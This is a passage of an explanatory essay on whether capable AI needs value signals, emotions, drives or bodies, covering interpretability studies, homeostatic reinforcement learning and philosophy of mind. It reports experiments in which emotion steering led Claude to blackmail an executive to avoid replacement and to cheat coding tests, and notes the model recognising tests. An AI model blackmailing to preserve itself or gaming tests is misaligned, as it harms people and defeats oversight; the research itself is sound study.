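This looks like evidence that reasoning depends on an internal sense of how well things are going, but the length of the answers could explain part of the pattern. Recalling a fact takes a few tokens, while solving a problem can take hundreds, and the model can go wrong at any of them. If the damage caused a fatal mistake at 0.2 per cent of tokens, a five-token answer would avoid one 99 per cent of the time, and a 300-token solution only 55 per cent of the time. General damage could therefore severely impair mathematics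 and leave recall almost intact, even if the damaged units had nothing to do with value. The researchers also ran the recall tests only with layer 2 damaged, where mathematics suffered least. After damage to layer 5, the model solved 1.2 per cent of problems, and it may have lost much more than its estimate of success.

Setting a unit to zero removes the information it carried, but if the unit's activity is normally far from zero, this can also disrupt later layers by giving them an input unlike any they received in training. Replacing the activity with its usual average would reduce this disruption.

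Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that their value units overlap with units that have unusually large activity. They tested four other ways of choosing extreme units or weights, and the largest resulting drop on MATH500 was 9.4 percentage points, compared with 38.2 for the value units in the same layer. Large activity is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but they still list it as unresolved. They also don't know whether they would find the same units with a probe trained on a different set of answers. They describe the experiments as preliminary and haven't tested models with more than 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), although the leading commercial models are probably much larger.

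People with damage to the vmPFC usually keep the reasoning that intelligence tests measure but lose practical judgement, whereas this model lost its reasoning. The model's value is also closer to confidence, because it means how likely an answer is to be marked correct, while value for the woman with two job offers means how much each job is worth to her. Activity in the vmPFC also tracks a person's confidence, so there is some overlap in function, but Xu and colleagues say that their terms don't establish a biological correspondence.

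### Knowing and choosing

Researchers can also test practical judgement in models, with gambling tasks somewhat like the one Elliot failed. Thomas Schmied and colleagues (2025) had models choose between slot machines with different, unknown average payoffs. A good player tries enough machines to find the best one and then sticks with it. Google's small open Gemma 2 models tended to settle too early on whichever machine had paid best so far.

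The researchers then asked a model to use a standard formula that raises the scores of machines the model has rarely tried. The model's reasoning was correct 87 per cent of the time. When it had worked out the right choice, it still picked that machine only 21 per cent of the time, and it picked the machine with the best record so far 58 per cent of the time. Half the vmPFC patients in the 1997 Iowa experiment also chose badly even though they knew which choices were better.

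The researchers reduced the problem by training the models with reinforcement learning on their own reasoning, without adding anything like a body or an emotion, so the problem isn't good evidence that these models lack somatic markers. A model trained mostly on text has had a lot of practice at writing explanations but very little at acting on them. The models were also small even for 2025, so the figures don't describe today's leading systems.

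Seungpil Lee and colleagues (2025) gave four commercial models $100 and a slot machine that paid three times the stake on 30 per cent of plays. A $10 bet therefore returned $9 on average, and the best policy was to stop. When every bet was $10, the models lost all their money in at most about 3 per cent of games. When they could choose the size of the bet, the share rose to between 6 and 48 per cent, depending on the model. Larger bets use up $100 faster, so some of that increase is arithmetic and is weak evidence about their judgement. Encouraging the models in the prompt to set themselves a target also led to more losses.

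Some of the models' explanations resembled those of problem gamblers, such as the hope of winning back what they had lost. Dopamine drugs can cause compulsive gambling in people, but these models had no dopamine, so their similar behaviour must have had another cause. The obvious candidate is human writing, which describes many gamblers. The experiment also doesn't show that a model needs fear to gamble sensibly, because a model that multiplied 0.3 by 3 would have found that the expected return was less than the stake, and could have stopped betting for that reason.

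### Emotion concepts in Claude

The most detailed search for something like emotion comes from Anthropic, which studied its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) started with a list of 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word, each about a character who felt that emotion. The stories could not use the word or a direct synonym, so the model had to convey the emotion through what the character did, said or thought.

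The researchers then recorded the model's activity as it processed each story, from the fiftieth token onward, and averaged the recordings for each emotion. They subtracted the mean for all the emotions from each average, which left what was distinctive about that emotion. They also removed patterns common in unemotional conversations. The result for each emotion is a vector, a direction in the space of possible hidden states. The further the model's activity lies in the "desperate" direction, the more strongly that concept is active.

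A vector made this way might only detect emotional vocabulary. To check, the researchers wrote messages in which changing a single number changed the meaning. In one, a cheerful user reported taking some Tylenol and asked for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000. The user sounded equally cheerful in both versions, so the vector responded to what the message implied.

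The vectors differ mainly in how pleasant or unpleasant the emotions are, and a second dimension runs from calm to intense emotions. These two dimensions correlate with people's ratings of emotion words at 0.81 and 0.66. The researchers don't find this surprising, and they suspect that a much simpler language program would show something similar, because the words people use already have this structure.

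### What the vectors do

Activity that accompanies a behaviour may not cause it. To test for causation, the researchers used steering, which means adding a vector to the model's hidden state, or subtracting it, while the model runs. They express steering strength as a fraction of the typical size of the model's activity, so a strength of 0.05 means the vector is 5 per cent of that size.

They first tested the model's preferences by having it choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and converting its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector to the description of an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. If two activities had been evenly matched, the model would now choose the altered one about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" added to it, and about 15 per cent with "hostile".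 Across 35 emotions, vectors that were naturally active when the model preferred an activity also tended to increase that preference when the researchers added them.

This test used a strength of 0.5, which is a heavy intervention. The researchers added the vector to the description, so they may also have changed how the model represented the activity. Similarly, a person might turn down a party invitation because someone said the party would be awful, even if they weren't in a bad mood.

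The other experiments used much weaker steering and studied more complex behaviour. In one scenario, the model played an AI assistant that read its company's emails. It learned that it would soon be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed him in 22 per cent of trials.

| Steering at a strength of 0.05 | Blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
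| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |

The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 here because the finished one recognised too often that it was being tested. The results are therefore evidence about what the vectors can do, but they don't measure how often the released model would blackmail anyone.

Different unpleasant emotions had different effects. Steering towards either "sad" or "happy" reduced blackmail. Reducing nervousness increased blackmail, and the model then expressed fewer moral doubts. A little anger also increased blackmail, but a lot of anger made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, so it lost its leverage. This pattern would be hard to explain if the vectors for negative emotions just made the model behave worse.

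In a third experiment, the model had to write code that passed a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all. It could say so, or it could cheat by exploiting a flaw in the tests. Across seven such tasks, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when the researchers steered it strongly away from "desperate" and about 70 per cent of the time when they steered it equally strongly the other way. Cheating fell from about 65 to 10 per cent as they increased the "calm" vector. In one example, adding desperation led the model to cheat without making its writing sound desperate.

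This is relevant to the idea that a capable agent needs a signal to make it drop a plan that has stopped working. The model's "desperate" vector became more active as its honest attempts failed, and less active once the cheat had passed the tests. Patients with a damaged vmPFC have trouble giving up a choice that used to be rewarded. The signal helped the model give up its failing plan, but the model replaced it with a dishonest one. More desperation did not improve the model's judgement, although more calm did.

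Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions", meaning behaviour that resembles an emotional person's and depends on internal representations of the emotion. They don't claim that the model feels anything, and they found no lasting emotional state. The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whether it is the user's, the assistant's or a fictional character's. The researchers also trained a probe to detect a speaker's underlying emotion at every moment. It did well on their test conversations, but on ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotion.

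### Emotions or concepts of emotion?

The psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) that this isn't enough to count as emotion, even setting aside whether the model feels anything. They say emotions have two functions. Emotions interpret a situation flexibly, so the same event can frighten one person and excite another. They also reorganise how the whole system works. A frightened person attends to the threat, decides faster and prepares to flee, and these changes last for some time. Goldenberg and Gross think Claude has learned to represent concepts of emotion, and that those concepts affect its output as any other part of the context does.

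They say that a consistent vector for fear looks unlike fear in the brain, where studies find different patterns of activity in different people and situations. This argument is weak because the researchers obtained each vector by averaging over 1,200 stories, which would produce one consistent direction even if individual cases varied a good deal. The model's responses also varied with context. Two versions of a message described an anniversary party in identical words, but one said that the marriage had been going well and the other that it had been hard. The "happy" vector was much more active for the first version just before the model replied.

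Their second argument is better, but it covers several things, and the evidence differs for each:

- **Motivation.** Goldenberg and Gross write that the vectors don't shift the model's motivational state. Yet steering made the model more than three times as likely to blackmail someone, and it changed which activities the model chose. They list changes in the type and likelihood of responses among the evidence that would persuade them, and the experiments already provide some.
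- **Speed.** A model does the same amount of computation for every token, so fear can't make a single step faster. It could still make the model decide after fewer steps. In transcripts from Claude's training, vectors such as "unsettled" and "hysterical" were active when the model checked an answer over and over, but this shows only that the two went together.
- **Attention.** Language models have a mechanism, also called attention, that sets how much each earlier token influences the current one. Fear might concentrate it on the threatening parts of a prompt. The experiments that Goldenberg and Gross discuss concern what the model says and chooses, so they leave this open.
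- **Duration.** This is where the model differs most clearly from an animal. The researchers found no lasting state, and in the blackmail experiment they steered the model throughout, so they supplied the persistence themselves.

The model may not need a lasting state to behave as if it had one, because it can draw on any earlier part of the conversation. If it generated a desperate passage a page ago, its attention mechanism can retrieve that passage and reactivate the same concept. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that persistence may therefore be the wrong test for this kind of system. Their argument is reasonable as far as behaviour goes, but it relies on a mechanism unlike the brain's. In mice, for example, researchers stimulated cells in the hypothalamus and found that the resulting emotional state continued through the cells' own activity.

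Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, takes a position between these two views. Steering shows that the model uses its emotion concepts, since changing them changes its behavior. It doesn't show the coordinated change in attention, memory and readiness to act that is typical of emotion. Zare also points out that an emotion, unlike a belief, can't be checked against the facts. The nearest equivalent is checking whether the emotion suits the situation, and a vector alone doesn't provide a standard for that.

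An experiment could narrow this disagreement. Researchers could steer a model towards "afraid" for one paragraph, stop, and then measure how it handles the next few pages. If it concentrated on threats, remembered them better and reached decisions in fewer steps, that would be the sort of reorganisation Goldenberg and Gross ask for. The researchers would need to compare this with steering towards an unemotional concept at the same strength, in case any strong push has similar effects. They would also need to hide the steered paragraph from the model afterwards, so that it couldn't just continue in the same frightened style.

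### Learned from people or useful in itself?

Even if the vectors did everything an emotion should, they would be weak evidence that a capable machine needs emotions, because the model probably learned them from human writing. To predict what an angry customer or a desperate character will say next, a network has to represent anger and desperation. When developers then train it to act as an assistant, it can apply the same concepts to that role.

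Sofroniew and colleagues favour this explanation and have some evidence for it. The vectors work in much the same way for the user, the assistant and two strangers in a dialogue, so they don't seem to belong to the assistant. Most of the pattern was also present before the model was trained as an assistant. Across ordinary prompts, the vectors' activity before and after that training had a correlation of 0.83. The training mainly changed how active the vectors were, increasing the activity of those such as "brooding" and "reflective" and reducing that of those such as "playful" and "enthusiastic".

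Claude's emotion concepts show that a model trained on human text will pick up human emotional patterns, including the tendency to cut corners under pressure, but not that a system trained on something else would develop them. Biologists draw a similar distinction when two species share a feature. Eyes evolved separately in several groups of animals, which suggests that many kinds of animal benefit from them. If two species inherited their eyes from a common ancestor, the resemblance is much weaker evidence of that benefit. Claude's emotion concepts are more like inherited eyes, because the model acquired them from human text.

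The value units might be a better case of independent development. Text contains many remarks about hard problems, but a model can't learn from them how likely it is to solve a particular problem. The units seem to form early. When Xu and colleagues compared Qwen-2.5-7B with a version trained further by reinforcement learning, about 44 per cent of the top value units were the same, compared with about 1 per cent expected by chance. A network that has only learned to predict text may benefit from estimating whether a solution is going well, because good and bad solutions continue differently. If so, some kind of value signal may tend to appear in any system that learns to follow long arguments. That would support a modest version of the necessity claim, that a capable system needs to estimate its own progress, though evidence from one family of models trained on human text can't establish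 it.

The usefulness of these units also doesn't show that they are necessary, because a network trained without them might have found another way to do the same job. A stronger test would penalise a model throughout training for containing any readable estimate of success. If the model still learned to reason as well as an ordinary one, and no probe could find the estimate in another form, then reasoning wouldn't require one. Researchers could also remove all 171 emotion directions from Claude and give it long practical tasks that don't involve people, such as repairing a large program. If it did just as well, the emotion concepts would matter for dealing with people and for playing a human-like character, but not for intelligence in general.

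## Would a more capable machine need drives, a body or feelings?

Another way to investigate whether every capable machine needs signals of value or emotion is to start from the problems an intelligent agent faces and work out what any solution would require. People taking this approach have proposed that an agent needs a way to control its own attention, a body that can come to harm, or feelings. A machine can have one of these without the others. A computer's operating system controls which program runs next but has no body to protect. A robot vacuum cleaner has a body and returns to its charger before the battery runs out, but few people think it feels hunger.

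### An agent that has to interrupt itself

Herbert Simon, a psychologist and economist who helped found AI research, made an early version of the argument about attention in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). He was responding to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had objected that programs have no emotions and, unlike people, pursue one motive at a time. Simon started by assuming that a mind can attend to only a few things at once, that it has many needs, and that its surroundings can change without warning.

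Much of what follows from these premises doesn't require emotion. A program can drop a goal when it has reached it, when the result is good enough, when time runs out, or when every method it knows has failed. Simon calls the last two rules impatience and discouragement, but a program needs only a clock and a checklist to follow them. Several goals can wait in a queue or take turns. A single goal can also include many conditions. For example, a man may want his roast beef to be legally obtained, properly cooked and eaten in a dinner jacket.

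A queue works only if every need can wait its turn. An animal that starts looking for food when its reserves are nearly gone will starve, and one that finishes its meal before responding to a predator may be eaten. Simon therefore adds an interrupt system. Part of it monitors for anything urgent while the main work continues, and the system can suspend that work in response to a loud noise, a drop in the body's water or a worrying memory. He identifies emotion with this mechanism. He treats the racing heart and the conscious feeling as later effects of the interruption and mostly leaves them out of his account.

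Learning changes what interrupts a person. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while a skilled cyclist can talk and balance at the same time. Simon expects emotion to fade as a task becomes familiar and to be strongest where events are hardest to predict, often in dealings with other people. Interruptions can also come so fast that a person cannot organise any response, even to the danger that caused them.

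Sloman and Croucher's *Why robots will have emotions* (1981) extended the argument from one mechanism to the whole design of a mind. When something fulfils or violates a motive, or triggers a new one, it can disturb processes that other motives started. On this view, designers don't have to add emotions separately. In an online discussion in 1990, Sloman agreed that emotions may emerge from the behaviours a system needs to survive in the real world.

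This claim differs from Simon's. A capable agent needs emotion if emotion is the interrupt mechanism itself, but if emotion is a disturbance that such mechanisms sometimes cause, the agent may be unable to avoid it and still get no benefit from it. Similarly, an overloaded computer can spend so long switching between programs that it finishes none of them. This problem, which engineers call thrashing, is a normal hazard of sharing one processor, but computers don't need it to work.

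### What a scheduler or a value estimate can do

Ordinary software already does most of the jobs on Simon's list, with some limits.

| Job | Ordinary mechanism | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stop deliberating | A deadline, or a threshold for a good enough answer | Somebody has to choose the deadline or threshold |
| Share time among goals | A queue or fixed time slots | Takes no account of changes in urgency |
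| Respond to an emergency | An interrupt with a fixed priority | Covers only the emergencies its designer foresaw |
| Judge how much effort a problem deserves | A learned value estimate | Can fail in situations unlike those in training |

A value estimate can do part of what worry does for a person. A few lines of arithmetic make the chess program Stockfish search for longer when its evaluation of the position has just fallen or when its preferred move keeps changing.

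Good estimates are harder to get outside a game. Suppose the woman with two job offers asks a software agent to compare rents in the new city. While it works, an email arrives with news that the young company has lost its main investor. A simple queue would leave the email until the agent had finished with the rents. An agent that stopped for every message from the company would also stop for its newsletter. To do better, the agent has to estimate how much the news changes the value of its current task, and stop when reconsidering is worth more than the delay. This takes knowledge of the world as well as a value estimate. Simon's argument gives a good reason to think that a capable agent needs some way to decide when to interrupt a task, but it doesn't show that only an emotion could do this.

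### Something at stake

Another argument holds that control isn't enough, because a machine with nothing to lose has no reason of its own to prefer one outcome to another. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) start from the common idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and ask whose goals they are. A chess program's goals are its programmer's, while an organism's come from homeostasis, the regulation that keeps temperature, blood sugar and other conditions within the limits that allow life. Man and Damasio argue that in an unpredictable world an intelligent agent should likewise have its own overriding goal of staying intact. Something like feelings would then indicate how well it was doing.

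Such a robot would need a body that ordinary events could damage. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes a proposal in which sensors in a soft skin would detect a cut that threatened the parts inside. A neural network would connect the robot's internal state with what it saw and heard, and the robot might then invent ways to protect itself instead of relying on a fixed list of responses. Man and Damasio expect this to improve the robot's thinking more generally, because they think advanced thought grew out of mechanisms that first evolved to keep bodies alive.

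Even if they are right about evolution, a machine may not have to follow the same route. Feathers probably evolved for warmth or display before birds used them to fly, and aircraft fly without them. An agent may not need its own goals either. AlphaZero became one of the strongest chess players ever by pursuing a goal that people had given it. Having its own goals might matter more for an agent that has to work for years without instructions, but that would need separate evidence.

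The South African neuropsychologist Mark Solms gives feeling a more definite job in his book *The Hidden Spring* (2021). His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A living thing has several needs and must meet all of them.
2. The needs differ in kind, so plenty of one thing can't make up for a lack of another. Food doesn't cure thirst.
3. An animal can act on only a few needs at once, so it has to put them in order, often in situations for which it has no reflex or habit.
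4. Feelings make this possible. Each need has its own quality, and the animal feels better or worse as the need shrinks or grows, so it can tell whether an improvised action is working.

Solms concludes that feeling is the root of the mind and arises in the upper brainstem. He points to children born with almost no cortex, who are awake and show pleasure and distress, and to small brainstem injuries that cause coma. These cases are better evidence about where consciousness comes from than about cognitive performance, because the children have profound disabilities and don't learn to speak. The first three steps of his argument describe a control problem that a machine could have. He introduces feeling only in the fourth step, and he would need a further reason to think that no unfelt signal could serve the same function.

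In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that a machine without a body and needs could not have human intelligence. He pointed out that any situation contains endless facts, of which only a few matter. A programmer could write rules for picking out those few, but would then need more rules to say when the first ones apply, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because their bodies, needs and upbringing have already organised the situation before they start to reason. For example, someone who is tired, and whose knees bend, sees a chair as a place to sit.

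Dreyfus was attacking the AI of his day, which relied on explicit rules, and the regress was a serious problem for it. A language model's attention mechanism learns what is relevant from human writing rather than following explicit rules. A defender of Dreyfus could say that this knowledge is secondhand and will be missing where people never wrote down what mattered. That is plausible, but a body would still be only one way to learn what is relevant.

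### Hunger as a calculation

Homeostatic reinforcement learning makes part of this debate mathematical. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive reward from the state of the body instead of leaving it to a designer. Each regulated quantity, such as blood sugar or temperature, has a set point h* and a current level h. The drive, D, measures how far the body is from all its set points together:

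D = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The sum covers every regulated quantity, and n and m are constants. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = D before − D after

Keramati and Gutkin get realistic behaviour when n > m > 1. Suppose n is 4, m is 2, and an animal is 6 units short of food but lacks nothing else. Its drive is the square root of 6⁴, which is 36. A meal that raises its food level by 2 units cuts the shortage to 4 units and the drive to 16, so the reward is 20. The table shows the reward from the same meal for animals in other conditions.

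| Food shortage before the meal | Water shortage | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 6 | 6 | 50.9 | 39.4 | 11.5 |

Under the formula, a meal is worth five times as much to the hungriest animal as to a slightly hungry one, and it has negative value for an animal that is already full. It is worth less to a hungry animal that is also thirsty. Any departure from a set point adds to the drive, so extra food can't cancel a lack of water. The formula therefore satisfies Solms's second premise, although it has no term for feelings, and it is an example of a single reward that changes with the agent's needs.

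The theory also gives a reason for discounting later rewards. Suppose an animal that is 6 units short of food can remove the shortage now or let it grow to 9 units first. Eating now brings a reward of 36. Waiting brings 36 − 81 = −45 and then 81, which also adds up to 36, so an agent that didn't discount would have no reason to avoid going dangerously hungry. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth −45 + 0.9 × 81 = 27.9. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points over time, with later deviations discounted in the same way.

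An agent with this kind of reward can learn to act before anything goes wrong. In an older experiment, animals received alcohol each day after a signal, and the alcohol lowered their body temperature. Over eight days the drop disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response because it kept them nearer their set point. A robot could use the same method to regulate its battery charge.

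### LeCun's built-in costs

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made drives part of a design for a general-purpose machine. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, gives the agent a module that calculates its "discomfort", a single number that the agent tries to keep low. The number is the sum of two parts:

- **The intrinsic cost** is hard-wired, and training can't change it. In a robot it might rise with a low battery, extreme heat or a heavy impact, and fall when the robot meets something new or has human company.
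- **The critic** learns to predict the intrinsic cost. The agent stores past situations along with the costs that followed, then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between predicted and actual cost.

The agent plans by proposing a series of actions and predicting their results with a world model, a learned simulator of its surroundings. The cost module scores the predicted states, and the agent revises the plan to lower the score. It carries out the first step or two, then plans again. Another module, the configurator, changes how much each cost counts so that the agent can concentrate on its current task.

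LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to the amygdala and other structures involved in reward, the critic to a part of the prefrontal cortex that predicts reward, and the agent's short-term memory to the hippocampus. He calls these parallels somewhat speculative. The amygdala is an odd match for the intrinsic cost, which can't learn, because animals rely on the amygdala to learn which sights and sounds predict harm. The hypothalamus and brainstem would fit better, and the design would then look much like Byrnes's steering and learning subsystems.

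LeCun also writes that agents of this kind will "inevitably possess the equivalent of emotions". He means that pain and hunger correspond to the intrinsic cost, and fear and elation to the critic's predictions. By that definition, AlphaZero would count as afraid whenever its network gave its position a low value. The conclusion follows from the definition, so it doesn't show that a machine needs anything beyond a cost and a forecast of it. Even these have a limited role in his design, since he rejects the claim that reward is enough for intelligence and expects most of the system to learn by predicting what it observes.

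Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) acknowledged that nobody had yet worked out exactly how to train the critic or build the configurator. The world model has come further. In 2025, Meta researchers trained a system called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, followed by about 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. It could then plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories it had never seen. It chose actions by how closely the predicted scene would match a picture of the goal, which a person had supplied, so it tested LeCun's ideas about prediction and planning but not his ideas about drives.

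### Agents with and without drives

Some of the clearest evidence that a built-in drive can improve performance comes from experiments on curiosity. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues trained agents on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring. They gave some agents an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar scenes. These agents averaged about 8,150 points, compared with 2,500 for agents that used the same learning method without it and 4,750 for an average person. This curiosity reward also raised the score from 0 to about 1,860 in another game, *Venture*, but made almost no difference in a third, *Solaris*.

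A later program, Go-Explore, averaged more than 43,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* without a curiosity reward. It kept a record of the places it had reached, returned to promising ones and explored from there. While exploring, it could restore a saved game, which an animal can't do. Its rule for choosing where to search still gave priority to places it had rarely visited. Some such preference for the unfamiliar seems very useful when rewards are scarce, but it doesn't have to be a drive.

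Other researchers have asked whether an agent should keep its drives separate. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, discusses agents made of several sub-agents, each of which learns to meet one need and competes with the others to decide what to do next. Zack Dulberg and colleagues (2023) compared such agents with ones that pursued a single overall score. In simulated worlds where agents had to keep several bodily variables steady, the divided agents coped better when their surroundings changed and when the number of needs grew. They also explored without special instruction to do so. This supports Vamplew's view that adding needs together can put an agent at a disadvantage, at least when its task is to look after a body.

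*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) studied pairs of simulated agents with "vulnerable" bodies, meaning that an agent in poor condition finds it harder to look after itself. In one version, an agent could observe its partner's internal state. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), which discusses research of this kind, reports that agents helped each other only when the partner's condition affected their own drive. Under Man and Damasio's proposal, a robot that puts its own survival first might protect itself at people's expense, though they suggested that empathy would prevent this. If these simulations are a guide, the robot's drives would have to depend on people's welfare, because knowing how people felt wouldn't be enough.

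The same 2025 paper describes agents that behave as if they wanted to survive, although nobody rewards them for it. They try to keep as many future actions and situations open as they can. Death would end all their options, so they avoid it. When their energy is low they go straight to food, and otherwise they roam. Self-preservation can follow from another goal, so a designer may not need to build it in.

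Engineers are also applying drives to navigation. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026), a signal based on needs such as low energy and time pressure changes how an agent learns and chooses, and discourages wasteful actions as supplies run down. A conventional planner that took fuel and time into account could also waste less, so a useful test would compare the agent with a planner that has the same information.

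The homeostatic experiments are limited evidence about intelligence. The task is usually to keep a simulated body in good condition, so an agent rewarded for exactly that should do well. Being better at finding food and water in a small simulated world doesn't show that the agent would be better at proving theorems or running a company.

### Real danger and felt hunger

The agents in most of these experiments can't come to harm. Their hunger is a number in a computer's memory, and researchers can restart the program if an agent dies, so any benefit must come from information about a body and rewards tied to it. This suggests that a machine with a body to look after should monitor it, but not that a machine must be physically vulnerable to think well. Similarly, people with little feedback from their bodies often did well on the gambling task that Damasio's group used to test somatic markers.

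A body could still help a machine learn about the physical world. LeCun argues that text leaves out much of the common sense people get by interacting with that world. A robot that drops cups and bumps into tables might learn about weight and balance more easily than a model that only reads about them. It would benefit from this experience even if the collisions couldn't damage it.

Researchers could separate the effect of warnings and rewards from the effect of real danger by comparing two identical robots. Falls and low batteries would have their normal consequences for one robot. Engineers would protect the other from harm but give it the same warnings and rewards as the first. If both learned and handled new tasks equally well, the benefit would come from the signals. If the robot in real danger did better, that would be the first good reason to think that being at risk matters in itself.

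No similar experiment can yet test for feeling, because researchers have no accepted way to tell whether a machine feels anything. In Science News' *‘Feeling & Knowing’ explores the origin and evolution of consciousness*, Damasio says that robots would need "a bit of vulnerability" to be conscious, and that a computer able to sense departures from homeostasis would be on the way to having feelings. He could be right about that even if a machine without feelings performed just as well.

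Anyone who thinks that performance depends on feeling has to explain what the feeling changes. If it changes what a machine notices, learns or does, engineers can try to produce the same changes with an ordinary signal, as the homeostatic formula does for hunger. They may fail, or they may find that a machine with all the right signals also has feelings. The evidence so far favours giving a capable agent ways to set priorities, explore what it doesn't know and abandon bad plans, but it doesn't indicate that these functions work only in an agent with feelings.

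## What does physicalism imply about building these abilities in a machine?

A short argument seems to settle what machines can do without any experiments on brains or robots. People are physical things and people can think, so a physical machine must be able to think as well. That version skips some steps. The full argument has three premises:

1. Physical processes produce every human ability.
2. An ability depends on how those processes are organised, meaning what causes what, and not on the material they happen in.
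3. Engineers can feasibly build the same organisation in another material.

If all three premises are true, a machine could match people. Physicalism is the view that everything mental is physical or wholly determined by the physical. It supports only the premise that physical processes produce human abilities, so a physicalist can reject the other two.

On a common definition of physicalism, two things that are physically identical must also be mentally identical. An atom-for-atom copy of the woman with two job offers would therefore hesitate over them just as she does. But a computer is physically very different from her, so any conclusion about it depends on which of her physical details matter. Sometimes the material matters, as it does in digestion. A stomach is entirely physical, but a computer running a perfect model of one can't digest food.

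The argument doesn't need physicalism if it is only about performance. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, on which conscious experience is not physical. He still thinks the evidence suggests that the brain is a mechanical system whose parts interact according to laws. If so, physical causes can account for what people do, whether or not conscious experience is physical.

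### Three theories of what a mental state is

In the 1950s, the philosophers Ullin Place and J. J. C. Smart defended the identity theory, which holds that each type of mental state is identical to a type of brain state. The theory is consistent with the fact that a person can know she is in pain without knowing anything about neurons. She can also know that a stove is hot without having heard of molecules, even though temperature is a matter of how energetically molecules move.

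Hilary Putnam raised a different objection in *The nature of mental states* (1975; first published in 1967). If pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain, that state must be possible in the brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses, and impossible in any creature that can't feel pain. The theory also has to work for every other mental state, so it would be false if even one, such as hunger, had a different chemical basis in octopuses and mammals. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that such a case exists, though he admitted that evolution might have reached the same brain state twice, as it produced nearly identical eyes in octopuses and mammals.

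His alternative was functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states. He described an organism with a "machine table", a list of what it does and which state it enters next, with probabilities, for every combination of state and sensory input. A table for a very simple animal might look like this:

| Current state | Input | Action | Next state |
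|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Food in view | Eats | Full (90%) or hungry (10%) |
| Hungry | No food | Searches | Hungry |
| Full | Food in view | Ignores it | Full (80%) or hungry (20%) |
| Full | No food | Rests | Full (80%) or hungry (20%) |

In this animal, hunger is whatever state makes it eat, search and become full in this pattern. The table would be the same whether the body were made of flesh, silicon or anything else. Putnam pointed out that even a body joined to a soul could follow such a table, so a functionalist need not be a physicalist.

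Putnam also suggested that a creature that can feel pain must have something like a "preference function" that ranks outcomes, some ability to learn from experience, and sensors for bodily damage whose signals rank very low among its preferences. This is close to a functional description of reward circuits. But he did not claim that a creature must be able to feel pain to plan a journey or prove a theorem.

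John Searle's theory, which he called biological naturalism, holds that the brain causes mental states through its biology and that running the right program is not enough to produce them. In his best-known example, from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook to match Chinese questions with Chinese answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle allowed that a material other than neurons could produce a mind if it had the same causal powers as the brain. Because his example assumes that the answers are good, it challenges whether a program can understand, but not whether it can perform as well as a person.

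If engineers replaced the woman's dopamine circuit with a silicon one and she behaved exactly as before, supporters of the three theories would describe the result differently.

| Theory | What wanting a drink is | What the silicon circuit provides |
|---|---|---|
| Identity theory | A type of brain state | No human wanting, if that brain state involves dopamine |
| Functionalism | A state with certain causes and effects | Wanting, if the causes and effects match closely enough |
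| Biological naturalism | A state that the brain's biology causes | Wanting only if silicon has the relevant causal powers |

The example assumes that she still reaches for the glass, so this is true on all three theories. None of the theories implies that engineers could or couldn't build a circuit that good.

### How finely must a function be copied?

Functionalists usually accept multiple realizability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* defines as the thesis that many distinct physical kinds can realise a single mental kind. Research on reward offers a candidate example with more evidence than Putnam's octopus, which was a guess. In 1993 Martin Hammer found that stimulating a single neuron in a honeybee's brain just after the bee smelled an odour taught it to respond to the odour as if sugar had followed. That neuron appears to use octopamine rather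 than dopamine, so bees and monkeys seem to use different chemicals for a similar teaching signal.

An argument from William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999) casts doubt on examples of this kind. In Cao's summary (*Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, 2022), philosophers describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely, which makes it look as if different brains produce the same state. If both are described coarsely, the bee and the monkey each have a signal that teaches them about rewards, carried by a chemical from the same family. In finer detail the chemicals differ, but so do the signals, since a bee's sugar signal doesn't do everything that dopamine does in a monkey. Neither description gives a clear case of the same function in different material.

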